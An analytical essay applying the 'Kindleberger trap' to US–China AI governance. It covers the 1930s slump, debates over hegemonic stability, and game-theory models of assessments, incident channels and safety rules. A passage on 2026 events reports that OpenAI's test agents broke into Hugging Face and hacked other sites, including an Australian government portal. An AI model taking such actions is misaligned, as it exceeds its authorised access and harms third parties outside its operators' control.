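# The Kindleberger trap in United States–China relations over AI governance

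## What Kindleberger and Nye argued

The Kindleberger trap is a period in which the established leading power no longer supplies global public goods and the rising power does not take over. A global public good is a benefit that is hard to deny to any country and that one country can use without leaving less for others. The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the phrase in January 2017, shortly before Donald Trump first took office. He named it after Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had attributed the depth of the Great Depression to such a failure. Nye was writing about the United States and China, and his examples were the climate, finance and the sea lanes. The question of who will supply public goods now also arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Here the goods are shared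 scientific assessment of the risks, warnings about incidents, and common safety rules.

Kindleberger and Nye both reasoned from a difference between small and very large countries in their incentives to provide public goods. Countries can free ride on public goods, enjoying them without contributing. When a navy keeps a strait open, for example, merchant ships from countries that contributed nothing sail through as safely as the rest. A small country has little reason to contribute, because its contribution would barely change what it gets. A very large country's contribution may decide whether the good exists at all, and that country may gain enough to contribute even when others do not.

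### The slump of the 1930s

Kindleberger helped to design the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe after the Second World War, before he taught at MIT. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), he asked why the downturn of 1929 was so widespread, deep and long. He thought the international economy does not right itself after a large shock, so some country has to steady it. Britain had done so up to 1913 but lacked the means by 1929. The United States had the means but did not see the task as its own. *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, by the Berkeley economists Eichengreen and DeLong, quotes his summary that "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". Each government turned to protecting its own national interest, and all of them ended up worse off.

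In the first edition, Kindleberger gave the stabilising country three jobs. One was to keep a relatively open market for distress goods, which producers must sell at almost any price because their usual buyers have gone. If one big economy keeps buying, exporters can still earn the foreign currency they need to pay their debts. Kindleberger (1988) recounted in *The 1930s and the 1980s* that after the Wall Street crash, American banks cut off credit to traders in imported commodities, and the prices of coffee, copper, rubber, tin and several others fell by 10 to 25 per cent. The United States then enacted the Hawley-Smoot tariff in June 1930, and more than forty countries retaliated. Kindleberger called the tariff a disaster in the deflation that followed the crash, though he disagreed with writers who held that it had set off the crash itself.

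The stabiliser also had to make long-term loans abroad, and to lend more when business was slack, so that borrowers received capital when their export earnings fell. American lenders did the reverse. From 1928 the stock-market boom pushed up interest rates in New York and sharply reduced foreign lending, which hurt Germany, Australia, Argentina and other countries that depended on American loans. New foreign bond issues recovered from $80 million in the third quarter of 1929 to $430 million in the second quarter of 1930, but confidence did not recover, and investors were abandoning the weaker foreign borrowers as early as March 1930.

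The remaining job was discounting in a crisis, which meant lending cash against assets that nobody will buy in a panic. A central bank does this within its own country as lender of last resort, but in 1931 nobody did it across borders. The panic began that May in Vienna, a minor financial centre. It spread to Berlin because German banks held deposits in Vienna, then to London, whose merchant banks had lent to Germany, and to New York. The Bank for International Settlements tried to raise a rescue loan for Austria, but it was too new and too small. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. Kindleberger judged that the United States and France did not yet recognise any responsibility beyond their own borders.

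In the second edition, published in 1986, Kindleberger expanded the list to five, in a passage reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise. He kept the open market, long-term lending and last-resort lending, and added policing a relatively stable system of exchange rates and coordinating macroeconomic policies such as interest rates and budgets. The events of 1931 help explain why he wanted both. When Britain took the pound off gold, some two dozen other countries devalued almost at once, and a devaluation makes a country's exports cheaper at its neighbours' expense. Meanwhile, central banks had been raising interest rates in competition with one another to attract gold. The increases offset one another, so they failed to draw in gold and made credit more expensive everywhere.

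### Nye's two traps

In *The Kindleberger Trap*, Nye (2017) warned the incoming American president of two opposite dangers in dealing with China. The better known is the Thucydides trap, in which an established power grows so afraid of a rising one that the two go to war, as Sparta and Athens did in the fifth century BC. The political scientist Graham Allison had counted sixteen such confrontations since 1500 and found that twelve ended in a major war. Nye distrusted the count. Britain, for example, let Prussia create a German empire in the nineteenth century but fought that empire in 1914, and it is not obvious whether this is one case or two. He also thought that bad decisions did more than impersonal forces to cause the war between Sparta and Athens. In *The Rise of China*, however, Nye (2020) still called the metaphor an important warning.

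Nye himself added the danger of a China "that seems too weak rather than too strong". The word "weak" blurs Kindleberger's clear distinction between a country that cannot act and one that will not. Nye was concerned with willingness. He asked whether China, as its power grew, would free-ride on an order it had not created, and he compared it to the United States in the 1930s, which had growing means but no habit of contributing. A few weeks after the column appeared, The Diplomat's *China's Global Governance Challenge and Domestic Reforms* (2017) instead took it as a warning about a China too weak to take on international responsibility.

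Nye called China's record up to then mixed. China had become the second-largest funder of United Nations peacekeeping and had taken part in UN programmes on Ebola and climate change. In 2015 it had launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which some observers saw as a rival to the World Bank, but the new bank followed international rules and worked with the World Bank. But China had also rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. Nye concluded that Beijing was trying to gain influence within the existing order rather than overthrow it. He added that this might change if Trump pressed and isolated China until it became a "disruptive free rider".

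*American Leadership and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (Nye, 2021), a longer essay from the first months of the Trump administration, adds that China accepted World Trade Organization rulings against it and worked with the United States on norms for cyber conflict in 2015. In nearly all of these examples, China took part in arrangements that others had built, in fairly calm conditions. The examples count against the charge that China contributed nothing, but they offer little evidence of whether a country will take on a large burden for everyone in the middle of a crisis, which was Kindleberger's main concern.

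### When the leader withdraws as well

Nye's column was mainly a warning about a rising power that free-rides. American withdrawal prompted an extended version, in which both powers refuse to supply public goods. Nye moved partly towards that version in the longer essay, where he argued that China was not about to replace the United States. By his figures, China's economy was worth $11 trillion and America's $20 trillion, and America spent four times as much as China on its military. He worried more about whether Americans would keep using their power. The Senate had never ratified the Law of the Sea treaty, although the United States relied on its principles in the South China Sea. Congress had taken five years to honour a promise to shift voting shares in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from Europe to China, although the change would have cost almost nothing. Nye ended by suggesting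 that domestic populism might threaten America's role in supplying public goods more than China's rise did.

By August 2026 the extended version had become a standard interpretation. Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) says that the United States designed the postwar system and now threatens it, and that China is "both unable and unwilling" to replace the United States as leader. The commentary is about trade and finance, and mentions AI only as one of the fields in which smaller groups of countries might still cooperate.

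Kindleberger's own work gives the extension some support. Eichengreen and DeLong report that he listed three bad futures at the end of the 1973 book. In the first, the United States and Europe compete for leadership. In the second, one is unable to lead and the other is unwilling, as happened from 1929 to 1933. In the third, each keeps a veto and neither proposes a programme of its own. Fifteen years later he thought American leadership was waning and saw "a faltering leader with no heir apparent", since West Germany and Japan showed little desire to lead.

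Unlike Britain, which had run out of means in 1931, the United States of 2026 still has them, on the extended reading, but has decided to stop using them. A later administration could reverse that decision without any shift of power between states.

### Was a missing leader to blame?

Economic historians disagree about whether Kindleberger got the 1930s right. The main objection comes from Barry Eichengreen, who co-wrote that admiring preface. Political scientists had built Kindleberger's idea into the "theory of hegemonic stability", which holds that international rules work well only under one dominant country, a hegemon. In *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, Eichengreen (1987) tested this theory against a century of monetary history and found several shortcomings.

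No single country managed the international financial system during the supposed golden age before 1914. London was the leading financial centre, but in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907 the Bank of England was a potential borrower of last resort rather than a lender. In the 1960s, when the United States was the dominant economy, a group of ten countries organised rescues jointly. Eichengreen found one clear case of a hegemon fully managing the system, in the years just after 1945, and he thought such cases rare.

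For the interwar years, Eichengreen put much of the blame on central banks' competition for gold. France's share of the world's monetary gold rose from 13 per cent in 1928 to 28 per cent in 1932. By the end of 1932, France and the United States together held nearly 63 per cent, and other countries had to shrink credit to defend their remaining gold. Britain quickly borrowed $650 million in New York and Paris in 1931 but still had to abandon gold. Eichengreen argued that if investors had sound reasons to doubt the pound, more loans would only have postponed the collapse. In a later book, *Golden Fetters*, Eichengreen (1996) mainly blamed the gold standard itself. He argued that it carried the American downturn abroad, magnified it, and stopped governments from rescuing their banks, and that recovery came once countries had left it.

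He also used a small model to question the logic. Two countries share world output, the smaller with a share *s* and the larger with 1 − *s*. Either can devalue to take an amount of output *g* from the other. Each devaluation damages the monetary system at a total cost *c*, which the countries bear in proportion to their size. The small country gains from an unanswered devaluation when *g* is greater than *s* × *c*. The large one gains from retaliating only when *g* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *c*. If *s* is small, there is a wide range of values of *g* between these thresholds, where the small country devalues and the large one does not retaliate. If the countries are equal in size, the thresholds are the same, so either neither wants to devalue or each holds off because it knows the other will retaliate. In this model, a dominant country keeps its own commitments but has little reason to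 enforce anyone else's, and two powers of similar size are more stable. The result depends on each country being able to see the other's devaluation and retaliate.

Kindleberger had replies to much of this. His account already included France, which he saw, according to Kirkus Reviews (1973), as a middling power, too small to have responsibility forced on it and too large to behave irresponsibly without doing harm. In his experience, cooperation also needed somebody to start it. A lender of last resort may have to act within hours, while the IMF decides slowly. The central banks' network of emergency credit lines was fast enough, but only when the banks with strong currencies led. Before the World Economic Conference of 1933, Poland, Belgium, Japan, Britain and others all made proposals, but Kindleberger recalled that Washington ignored them because they amounted to Americans spending their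 own money.

Kindleberger later stated the claim more modestly. In *The International Lender of Last Resort*, Kindleberger and Bernstein (2000) said that last-resort lending came from the world's leading financial centre, "often assisted by other countries". The 2008 crisis fits that description fairly well. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Federal Reserve lent dollars to the European, British and Swiss central banks through a programme described in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Charles Kindleberger, the Dollar System and Financial Crises*.

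The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Eichengreen wrote that the interwar years give the strongest evidence for the importance of a hegemon, and that the refusal to lend long-term and keep markets open surely made matters worse outside Europe. His evidence makes the strong claim look wrong, namely that only a single dominant country can supply stability. A narrower claim still holds: in the early 1930s the countries with the most resources did not act on the scale required, alone or together, and everyone suffered as a result. Nye's argument needs only the narrower claim, since he described public goods as the work of "coalitions led by the largest powers". Whether states can cooperate durably with no leader at all is a separate dispute.

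### What the diagnosis needs

The phrase "Kindleberger trap" fits a case only if there is a good that countries used to receive or now need, as the world needed emergency credit in 1931. The good must also be available to countries generally. A great power that stops subsidising its friends has withdrawn a benefit, but not a global public good.

The leading power must also have stopped supplying the good. If it keeps supplying the good while the rising power contributes nothing, the arrangement may be unfair, but nobody goes without. This condition is harder to apply to AI than it was to finance, because the technology is new and some of the goods that people want from governments may never have had a supplier. In those cases the leader has not withdrawn anything, so a critic has to show that it could have supplied the good and declined.

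Finally, the trap requires a successor that can supply the good but does not. Brookings describes China as both unable and unwilling, which combines two situations that call for different responses. If China lacks the expertise, the money or the trust of other governments to provide some good, appeals to its sense of responsibility will achieve nothing, and other countries would do better to build the capacity elsewhere. If it has all three and holds back, it is in the position of the United States in 1931, and the question is what would change its government's mind.

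## Which parts of AI governance are global public goods

What a leading power withdraws is a global public good only if it passes two tests, which economists call non-rivalry (one country's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludability (nobody can easily shut a country out). The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gave star-gazing as an example of something that passes both.

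Some goods pass only one of the tests. A satellite network can serve another country at no loss to its existing users, but its owners can exclude outsiders, so economists call it a club good. Any boat can catch fish in the open ocean, but each catch leaves fewer for the rest. These examples come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in 2025. The sixteen co-authors work at Western and Chinese institutions and do not all endorse every point.

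Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the outcome countries want, which is that AI systems do not cause disasters, from the tools that bring it about. The outcome passes both tests for a public good, much as a stable climate does, but many of the tools fail one or both. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are scarce, and whoever has them can keep them. A testing method loses nothing when more people use it, but its inventor can keep it secret. Scientific assessment, incident warnings and common safety rules are also tools, so each must be assessed separately.

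### Whose effort counts

How hard it is to supply a good that passes both tests depends on whose effort determines how much of it there is. Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorted global public goods on this basis. At one end are best-shot goods, whose level depends on the single largest effort. The two polio vaccines are an example. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded the research on both to benefit Americans, and the whole world now uses them.

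At the other end are weakest-link goods, whose level depends on the country that does the least. Eradicating a disease is the clearest case, because one country that still has the virus can reinfect all the others. Smallpox eradication was hard to fund even though its benefits far exceeded its cost. Barrett's chapter puts the cost at about $100 million over some ten years, on top of ordinary disease control, and the savings to the world at about $1.35 billion a year since. Yet voluntary contributions only trickled in, even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett thought that governments had not understood what they stood to gain.

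Aggregate-effort goods lie in between and depend on the combined effort of all countries. Protection of the ozone layer is an example. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that, without controls, the world would lose 15.7 per cent of its ozone by 2050. The loss would be 10.3 per cent if the United States alone made the cuts in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, and 1.9 per cent with the treaty in force. America's benefit from acting alone was 65 times the cost, so it had a strong reason to act even if others did not, but it could not prevent most of the loss by itself.

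### Published assessment

A scientific assessment here means a published expert judgement of AI capabilities and risks that several governments can rely on. It is close to a pure public good, because one government can use it without leaving less for others, and once it is online, nobody can easily keep a government from using it. It is also close to a best-shot good, because governments can all use the best report available, and ten shallow reports do not add up to a thorough one. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats this kind of knowledge as a public service and proposes a guiding role for the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, alongside a worldwide system for communicating AI science to everyone.

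Blomquist and colleagues divide the field a little differently. Their examples of best-shot goods are technical breakthroughs, such as better methods of formal verification (mathematically proving that a program does what its designers specified). They classify the joint development of assessment standards as an aggregate-effort good. The two classifications are compatible, because a testing standard gains value as more countries adopt it, while a sound finding about a dangerous capability is useful to a government even if no other government reads it.

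Assessment is not a perfectly pure case, for two reasons. The finished report may be open to all, but the evidence behind it often is not, since developers control access to their models and can keep test results private. Readers also have to trust the report. A rival government may dismiss an excellent report by one country's experts as propaganda, so a report is more useful when its authors come from several countries. Assessment therefore depends to a small degree on aggregate effort, though a few respected scientists from different countries may be enough.

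### A line between two capitals

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. The channel is a club good with two members. A warning is just as useful to one country when the other also has it, but third countries receive it only if one of the two passes it on.

Other countries may still benefit. If an American warning lets Chinese engineers contain a harmful AI system, the countries it would have reached next are safer too, even if they never learn of the warning. But they cannot rely on such warnings, because the two governments decide what to report based on their own interests.

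Disease reporting shows what a fully public version of an incident channel would look like. Barrett classed outbreak reporting as a global public good because every country can use the news to protect itself. In his account, Chinese authorities kept the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. China had no legal duty to report it, since the international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. An incident channel between two capitals would not have warned the other countries in the path of the disease.

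Having only two members makes the channel easier to maintain. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, interests are easier to align when a good is non-rivalrous but its suppliers can reserve it for those who have paid. On a bilateral line, each side gives warnings in exchange for the other's, and a side that stays silent can expect silence in return. Barrett used the Great Lakes to explain why this kind of reciprocity works best between two countries. If the United States pollutes, Canada can threaten to pollute too, and it has a reason to carry out the threat. In a large group, a country that stops contributing to a shared good to punish one defector also hurts everyone who has kept the agreement, so the threat is less credible.

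Blomquist and colleagues say that incident response protocols have strong public-good characteristics. They mean the written procedures for handling an accident, which any country can copy. Warnings about actual accidents are different, because two governments could publish an excellent protocol and still tell nobody else when something goes wrong.

### Rules and the careless developer

Anyone can read a published safety rule, but countries want the protection that comes from developers following it. That protection depends heavily on the least careful developers. If one country lets a developer release a system that attacks computers across borders, strict rules elsewhere will not keep its neighbours safe. Antibiotic resistance is similar. The World Health Organization warned in 2002 that poor prescribing in any country threatened the potency of vital drugs everywhere. Blomquist and colleagues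 draw the same conclusion for AI and suggest prioritising basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys it.

AI risk fits the weakest-link description only loosely. In the strict case, everyone else's care achieves nothing if one country fails, but with AI, one side's care still reduces the danger. Suppose two developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of each other. The chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls by nearly half, to 10 per cent, but it cannot fall further unless the other developer also becomes safer.

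Not every country counts as a link. In a review of *Why cooperate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) explained why true weakest-link goods are rare, remarking that the world can limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro. For frontier AI, the countries that matter most are the few whose developers can build such systems. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) offers a formal proof of an older conjecture that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation without an outside enforcer. The limit depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three countries to at least two hundred. It helps that frontier developers are concentrated in so few countries, but each additional country able to build these systems adds a link.

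### Doubts about the label

Many people now call AI safety as a whole a global public good. A group of prominent AI scientists from China and the West did so in Venice in September 2024, and a Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024 used a version of the phrase as its title. Blomquist and colleagues list these statements but are cautious about the label.

Their most serious worry is that safety research often makes AI more capable as well. Better interpretability, the ability to see how a model reaches its outputs, helps overseers spot trouble but may also help engineers build a stronger system. A government that fears its rival will therefore want to keep some safety research at home, which makes that research excludable even if it could benefit everyone. Developers are also tempted to describe ordinary product improvements as safety work.

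Blomquist and colleagues think that testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be clearly separated from capabilities work, but that research on aligning advanced systems with human intentions cannot. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares shareable safety work to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a similar division for an international safety project. Members would publish safety findings but keep commercially valuable inventions, which would give countries a reason to join. These proposals depend on being able to tell the two kinds of work apart, which may be hardest for alignment research.

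Another objection is that calling safety a global public good can make it seem like everyone's responsibility, even though a handful of firms and states create most of the risk at the frontier. Those firms and states can then use the lack of a global agreement as an excuse for inaction. Developing countries object for a different reason. They fear that uniform rules will slow their access to a technology whose dangers they did little to create. Climate negotiators met the same objection and wrote "common but differentiated responsibilities" into the UN climate convention.

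People also disagree about what safety means. Anomaly criticised Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover human rights and limits on genetic enhancement. He thought the idea appealed because it referred to outcomes that everybody can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views, and he wanted to separate what people collectively desire from what they should desire under some moral theory. Kaul, in *Providing (Contested) Global Public Goods*, noted that views differ widely even on how to maintain peace and security. Blomquist and colleagues count bias, privacy and human agency as parts of AI safety, and governments disagree sharply about some of those. Few would dispute that an AI system should not shut down hospitals in several countries at once, and the public-good label is easiest to defend when it refers to avoiding disasters of that kind.

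### A good that one country can supply

A small example shows why the difference between best-shot and weakest-link goods matters for the Kindleberger trap. Suppose a best-shot good, such as a thorough scientific assessment, is worth 100 to the world, in arbitrary units, and costs 30 to produce. If the leading power captures 40 of the benefit, it comes out 10 ahead even when it bears the whole cost alone. Other countries receive the remaining 60 without contributing, but their free-riding doesn't stop the good from being produced.

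Olson (1965) had already made this point about groups in general in *The Logic of Collective Action*, arguing that a member with a large enough stake may provide a good for the whole group out of self-interest. Kindleberger's stabiliser was a country in roughly that position. In Barrett's notation, the condition is that the benefit to the country with the most to gain exceeds the cost, or *B*₁ > *C*. Barrett thought the United States had met this condition in the case of polio vaccine.

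Power could then shift so that the leader and the rising power each capture 25 and the rest of the world captures 50. The good is still worth 100 and costs 30, so either power would lose 5 by supplying it alone (25 − 30 = −5). If they split the cost equally, each pays 15 and gains 10. The table gives the net gain for each combination of choices, with the leader's first.

| | Rising power pays | Rising power does not pay |
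|---|---|---|
| **Leader pays** | 10, 10 | −5, 25 |
| **Leader does not pay** | 25, −5 | 0, 0 |

If the rising power contributes, the leader gets 10 by contributing and 25 by refusing. If the rising power refuses, the leader gets −5 by contributing and 0 by refusing. Refusing is better in both cases, and the rising power faces the same figures, so both refuse and get nothing, although each would have got 10 if both had contributed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, a more even division of the benefit produces a Kindleberger trap without any change in either side's generosity or competence.

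The table leaves out the rest of the world, which has 50 at stake, more than the full cost of 30. The two powers are a subgroup that would gain from supplying the good for everybody, a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Such a subgroup has its own collective action problem, and its members may resent the free riders outside it. A coalition of middle-sized countries could also cover the cost if its members could agree on shares.

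If each power instead captured 40, either would gain 10 by supplying the good alone, but each would rather let the other supply it and gain 40. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One power will probably supply the good, perhaps after a long delay.

One way out of the prisoner's dilemma would be a contract under which neither power owes anything until both have committed 15. Refusing to sign would then bring 0 rather than 25, so neither power would be tempted to refuse. Barrett's imagined Great Lakes treaty works this way, since it takes effect only if both countries ratify it.

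Repetition can also help. Barrett (1999) observed that when countries play the game only once, with no authority above them, the collective good is lost. Suppose that the assessment needs new money every year, and that each power pays only as long as the other has always paid. Defaulting brings 25 once and nothing afterwards, while paying brings 10 every year. If a government values next year's gain at a fraction *d* of this year's, the yearly gains are worth 10 / (1 − *d*) in total, which exceeds 25 when *d* is above 0.6. Impatience reduces *d*, and so does doubt about whether the arrangement will last. Changes of government are one source of such doubt. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 American order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, until a new administration dropped it.

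### A good that needs both

Common safety rules, by contrast, can be modeled as a strict weakest-link good with the same costs and benefits. Each power pays 15 to make its own developers follow the rules, and each receives 25 only if both pay.

| | Rising power pays | Rising power does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pays** | 10, 10 | −15, 0 |
| **Leader does not pay** | 0, −15 | 0, 0 |

Now neither side gains from exploiting the other. If the rising power contributes, the leader gets 10 by contributing and 0 by refusing, so it wants to contribute. But if the rising power does not contribute, the leader loses its 15 and gets nothing in return. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate only if it is confident that the other will. The outcome is stable if both contribute or if neither does, so the two sides may end up not contributing even though both would prefer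 to cooperate.

Let *p* be one side's estimate of the chance that the other will contribute. A side that contributes gives up 15 for certain and receives 25 with probability *p*, so its expected gain is 25*p* − 15, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6. A government that puts the chance at 50 per cent will rationally refuse, even though it wants the rules and means no harm.

Verification lowers this threshold. If inspectors can detect cheating when the honest side has spent only 5 of the 15, that side can stop there. It then risks 5 for a possible gain of 10, and will cooperate if it thinks the chance of the other side complying is above one in three. Better knowledge of the danger has a similar effect. If a scientific assessment convinced both governments that the protection was worth 50 to each of them rather than 25, they would need only 30 per cent confidence, even without inspectors.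 Funding such an assessment can therefore make rules easier to agree on.

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) stressed that states must be able to tell cooperation from defection, which is difficult with AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that states could sign a safety agreement and continue the work in classified programmes or through private companies. The design of a rule can make compliance much easier to check. For decades, governments tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers flushed into the sea, but they could not check it. In the 1970s they instead required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which any port could inspect, and Barrett reported perfect compliance. By the same logic, a rule about equipment or procedures that inspectors can see will be easier to verify than a promise to develop AI carefully.

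Safety rules may not be an assurance game. Barrett's analysis of smallpox suggests checking whether the last country would want to comply once every other country had. If it would, confidence that the others will comply is enough. If it would rather stay out while the others bear the burden, the problem is a prisoner's dilemma. The example holds only if neither power gains from being the only one without rules, which rivals may not accept. Uncertainty about the danger could also change the game. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* cites work by Barrett and Dannenberg on climate thresholds, which found that a coordination game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma when the players do not know where catastrophe begins. AI involves similar uncertainty, because nobody knows how careless a frontier developer can be before the damage is global.

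If the rules turn out to be a prisoner's dilemma, the parties will need a penalty as well as verification. The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them in the controlled chemicals, and it took effect only after enough countries had joined to make the restrictions hurt. Barrett credited this design with turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

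Someone therefore has to pay for a missing best-shot good, either one large beneficiary or a group that can agree to share the cost. A missing weakest-link good requires countries to be confident that others will comply and to have some way to verify it. Even a rich and generous leader cannot supply it alone, because it can help with other countries' costs, as donors did for the poor countries where smallpox survived, but cannot comply for them. The absence of common rules is also only weak evidence of free riding, because two governments that both want the rules may each be waiting for a reason to trust the other.

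## The case that both powers are leaving a gap

Many people think the United States and China are neglecting the goods described above, but few of them call it a Kindleberger trap. They argue that AI systems have become dangerous enough for countries to need shared assessments, warnings and rules. In their view, the American government does not want to supply these through international bodies, the Chinese government mostly offers something else, and no other government or organisation has enough authority over the companies that build the most capable systems.

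### Who holds this view

*The AI Race Through a Geopolitical Lens*, a 2025 article in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's publication, is one of the few to name the trap in connection with AI. It mostly compares the two countries' chips, data centres and companies. Near the end, it lists what would suffer in such a trap, including trade, the monetary system, peacekeeping and freedom of navigation, but does not mention AI safety there. The article treats the AI race as part of a wider breakdown in world order and does not discuss which public goods AI itself requires.

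Orange Pill Wiki's *Kindleberger Trap* applies the idea directly to AI governance. According to the entry, the United States drives AI development but declines to lead on its governance, while China builds parallel infrastructure. An anonymous wiki is a weak authority, so the claim needs support from better-informed writers.

Other recent uses of the phrase are about the international order in general. In *The US, China and the Kindleberger Trap*, Buti and Bertoldi (2026) warned that an informal partnership between the two powers might avoid war but leave a leadership vacuum. In *Watch Out for the Kindleberger Trap*, the economist Kwan linked the danger to the second Trump administration's protectionist trade policies.

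In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025), who teaches legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School, described the AI gap without using the phrase "Kindleberger trap". He wrote that the United States was aggressively dismissing global AI governance. He expected China to gain influence in international organisations as a result, but thought the organisations themselves might lose influence. He added that neither country can fully deal with AI's risks alone.

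Werbach still saw five areas in which the two governments might work together, including frontier safety and methods for evaluating AI systems. He thought the governments might be closer than they seemed.

The most prominent person to describe the gap is Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who spoke in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026 during the annual meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group. According to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*, he said that "the absence of any global governance around AI is an enormous risk". He mentioned economic damage, biological hazards, and threats to democracy and human dignity. He added that the heads of the leading AI companies share the worry, and that industry leaders very rarely warn about their own industry.

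Carney wanted countries, at a minimum, to develop ways of monitoring AI and to share lessons on responding to incidents. That would cover part of assessment and part of incident coordination, but not common safety rules. He had raised the subject with China's president, Xi Jinping, the day before. Pollak quoted the Canadian government's account of that meeting in *Carney calls lack of global AI rules an 'enormous risk'*, an article for the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News. The two leaders agreed that stronger cooperation was important and that dialogue was urgent, but they did not agree on a regulator or a treaty.

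Carney overstated the gap when he said that there was no global governance. The United Nations already had a scientific panel on AI, and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel two months earlier. His remarks are better evidence of what the leader of a middle-sized country thinks it lacks than of a complete absence of governance. He also said that a framework was missing without accusing either power of failing to provide one.

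The most detailed account of the gap is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House. They say AI governance has failed because of the main players' interests, not a lack of foresight, so better summits and clearer principles would not be enough. They blame rivalry between the two powers as much as neglect by either, which makes their account more pessimistic than Werbach's.

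### Why the need has grown

The case for a gap rests partly on events in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) remarked that Washington and Beijing spent that week arguing about whose models other countries should use, although the most important news was what a model had done. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal. Other AI companies then reported similar incidents, according to Daily Sabah's coverage of the APEC meeting.

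The Australian case shows why a country's own laws may not be enough to protect it. An American company's software entered an Australian government website, and Australia had no authority over how the company tested that software. A prompt warning would have helped Australia and any other country whose sites were exposed. The incident is weaker evidence that countries need common rules, because stricter American regulation of the company might have prevented it.

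The International Monetary Fund was one of the institutions built to prevent another 1930s. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said in October 2026 that AI's risks might exceed its opportunities if there were no safeguards. According to Business Standard's *AI risks may outweigh benefits without safeguards, warns IMF chief*, she compared AI development to Formula One cars racing with no barriers to protect the audience.

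The gap could do the most harm in a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine financial markets freezing after a chain of AI failures, autonomous weapons crossing a red line, or people losing control of an AI system. They think such an event might break the political deadlock, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety. But they looked at the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governments respond best when they can use institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist. The failed rescue of Austria in 1931 fits this pattern. Governments that wait for an emergency before cooperating may lack the institutions they need to do it.

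### What each power offers

The American refusal is clearest in multilateral settings. On 19 November 2026, the day after Carney's remarks, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A month earlier, a senior US Treasury official, Erin Browne, had complained that the IMF was too fixated on risks to the world economy and should give more weight to opportunities such as AI. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the United States has an incentive to take this position because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it likes, so an international agreement would mostly restrict its own industry.

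The United States has kept some of its AI safety work, though. Werbach wrote that the Trump administration had narrowed the work of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI systems, to cybersecurity and alignment because officials recognised a danger of catastrophe in both. These areas also matter most for frontier risk. The administration gave up more on bias, privacy and misinformation, which are important but are not what Kindleberger's argument is about. The charge against Washington is therefore stronger if it is limited to what the United States supplies through international bodies.

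Beijing has been more willing to speak of public goods. When Xi opened an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he presented China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as a public good. He also announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, according to The Irish Times' *Amid a wall of blue tote bags* (2026). China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same time. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* (He, 2026) says WAICO stands for access for all countries and for giving development priority alongside safety.

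An open-weight model passes both of the economists' tests for a public good, because one country's download leaves no less for the others and the developer cannot take the model back. China therefore does supply some global public goods in AI. But a free model does not come with an assessment of its dangerous capabilities or a system for warning people when an agent escapes, and it may increase the need for both. Werbach suggested joint research on how to respond when hostile groups have powerful open models, including whether investigators could trace which model an attacker had used.

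In Shanghai, Xi did call for better measures to prevent loss of control of AI. Wilkinson and colleagues say the obstacle is verification, because China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training processes. Part of this obstacle doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their developers have already published the weights. Their training processes remain confidential, as do any weights that Chinese companies have not published.

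### Why others cannot fill the gap

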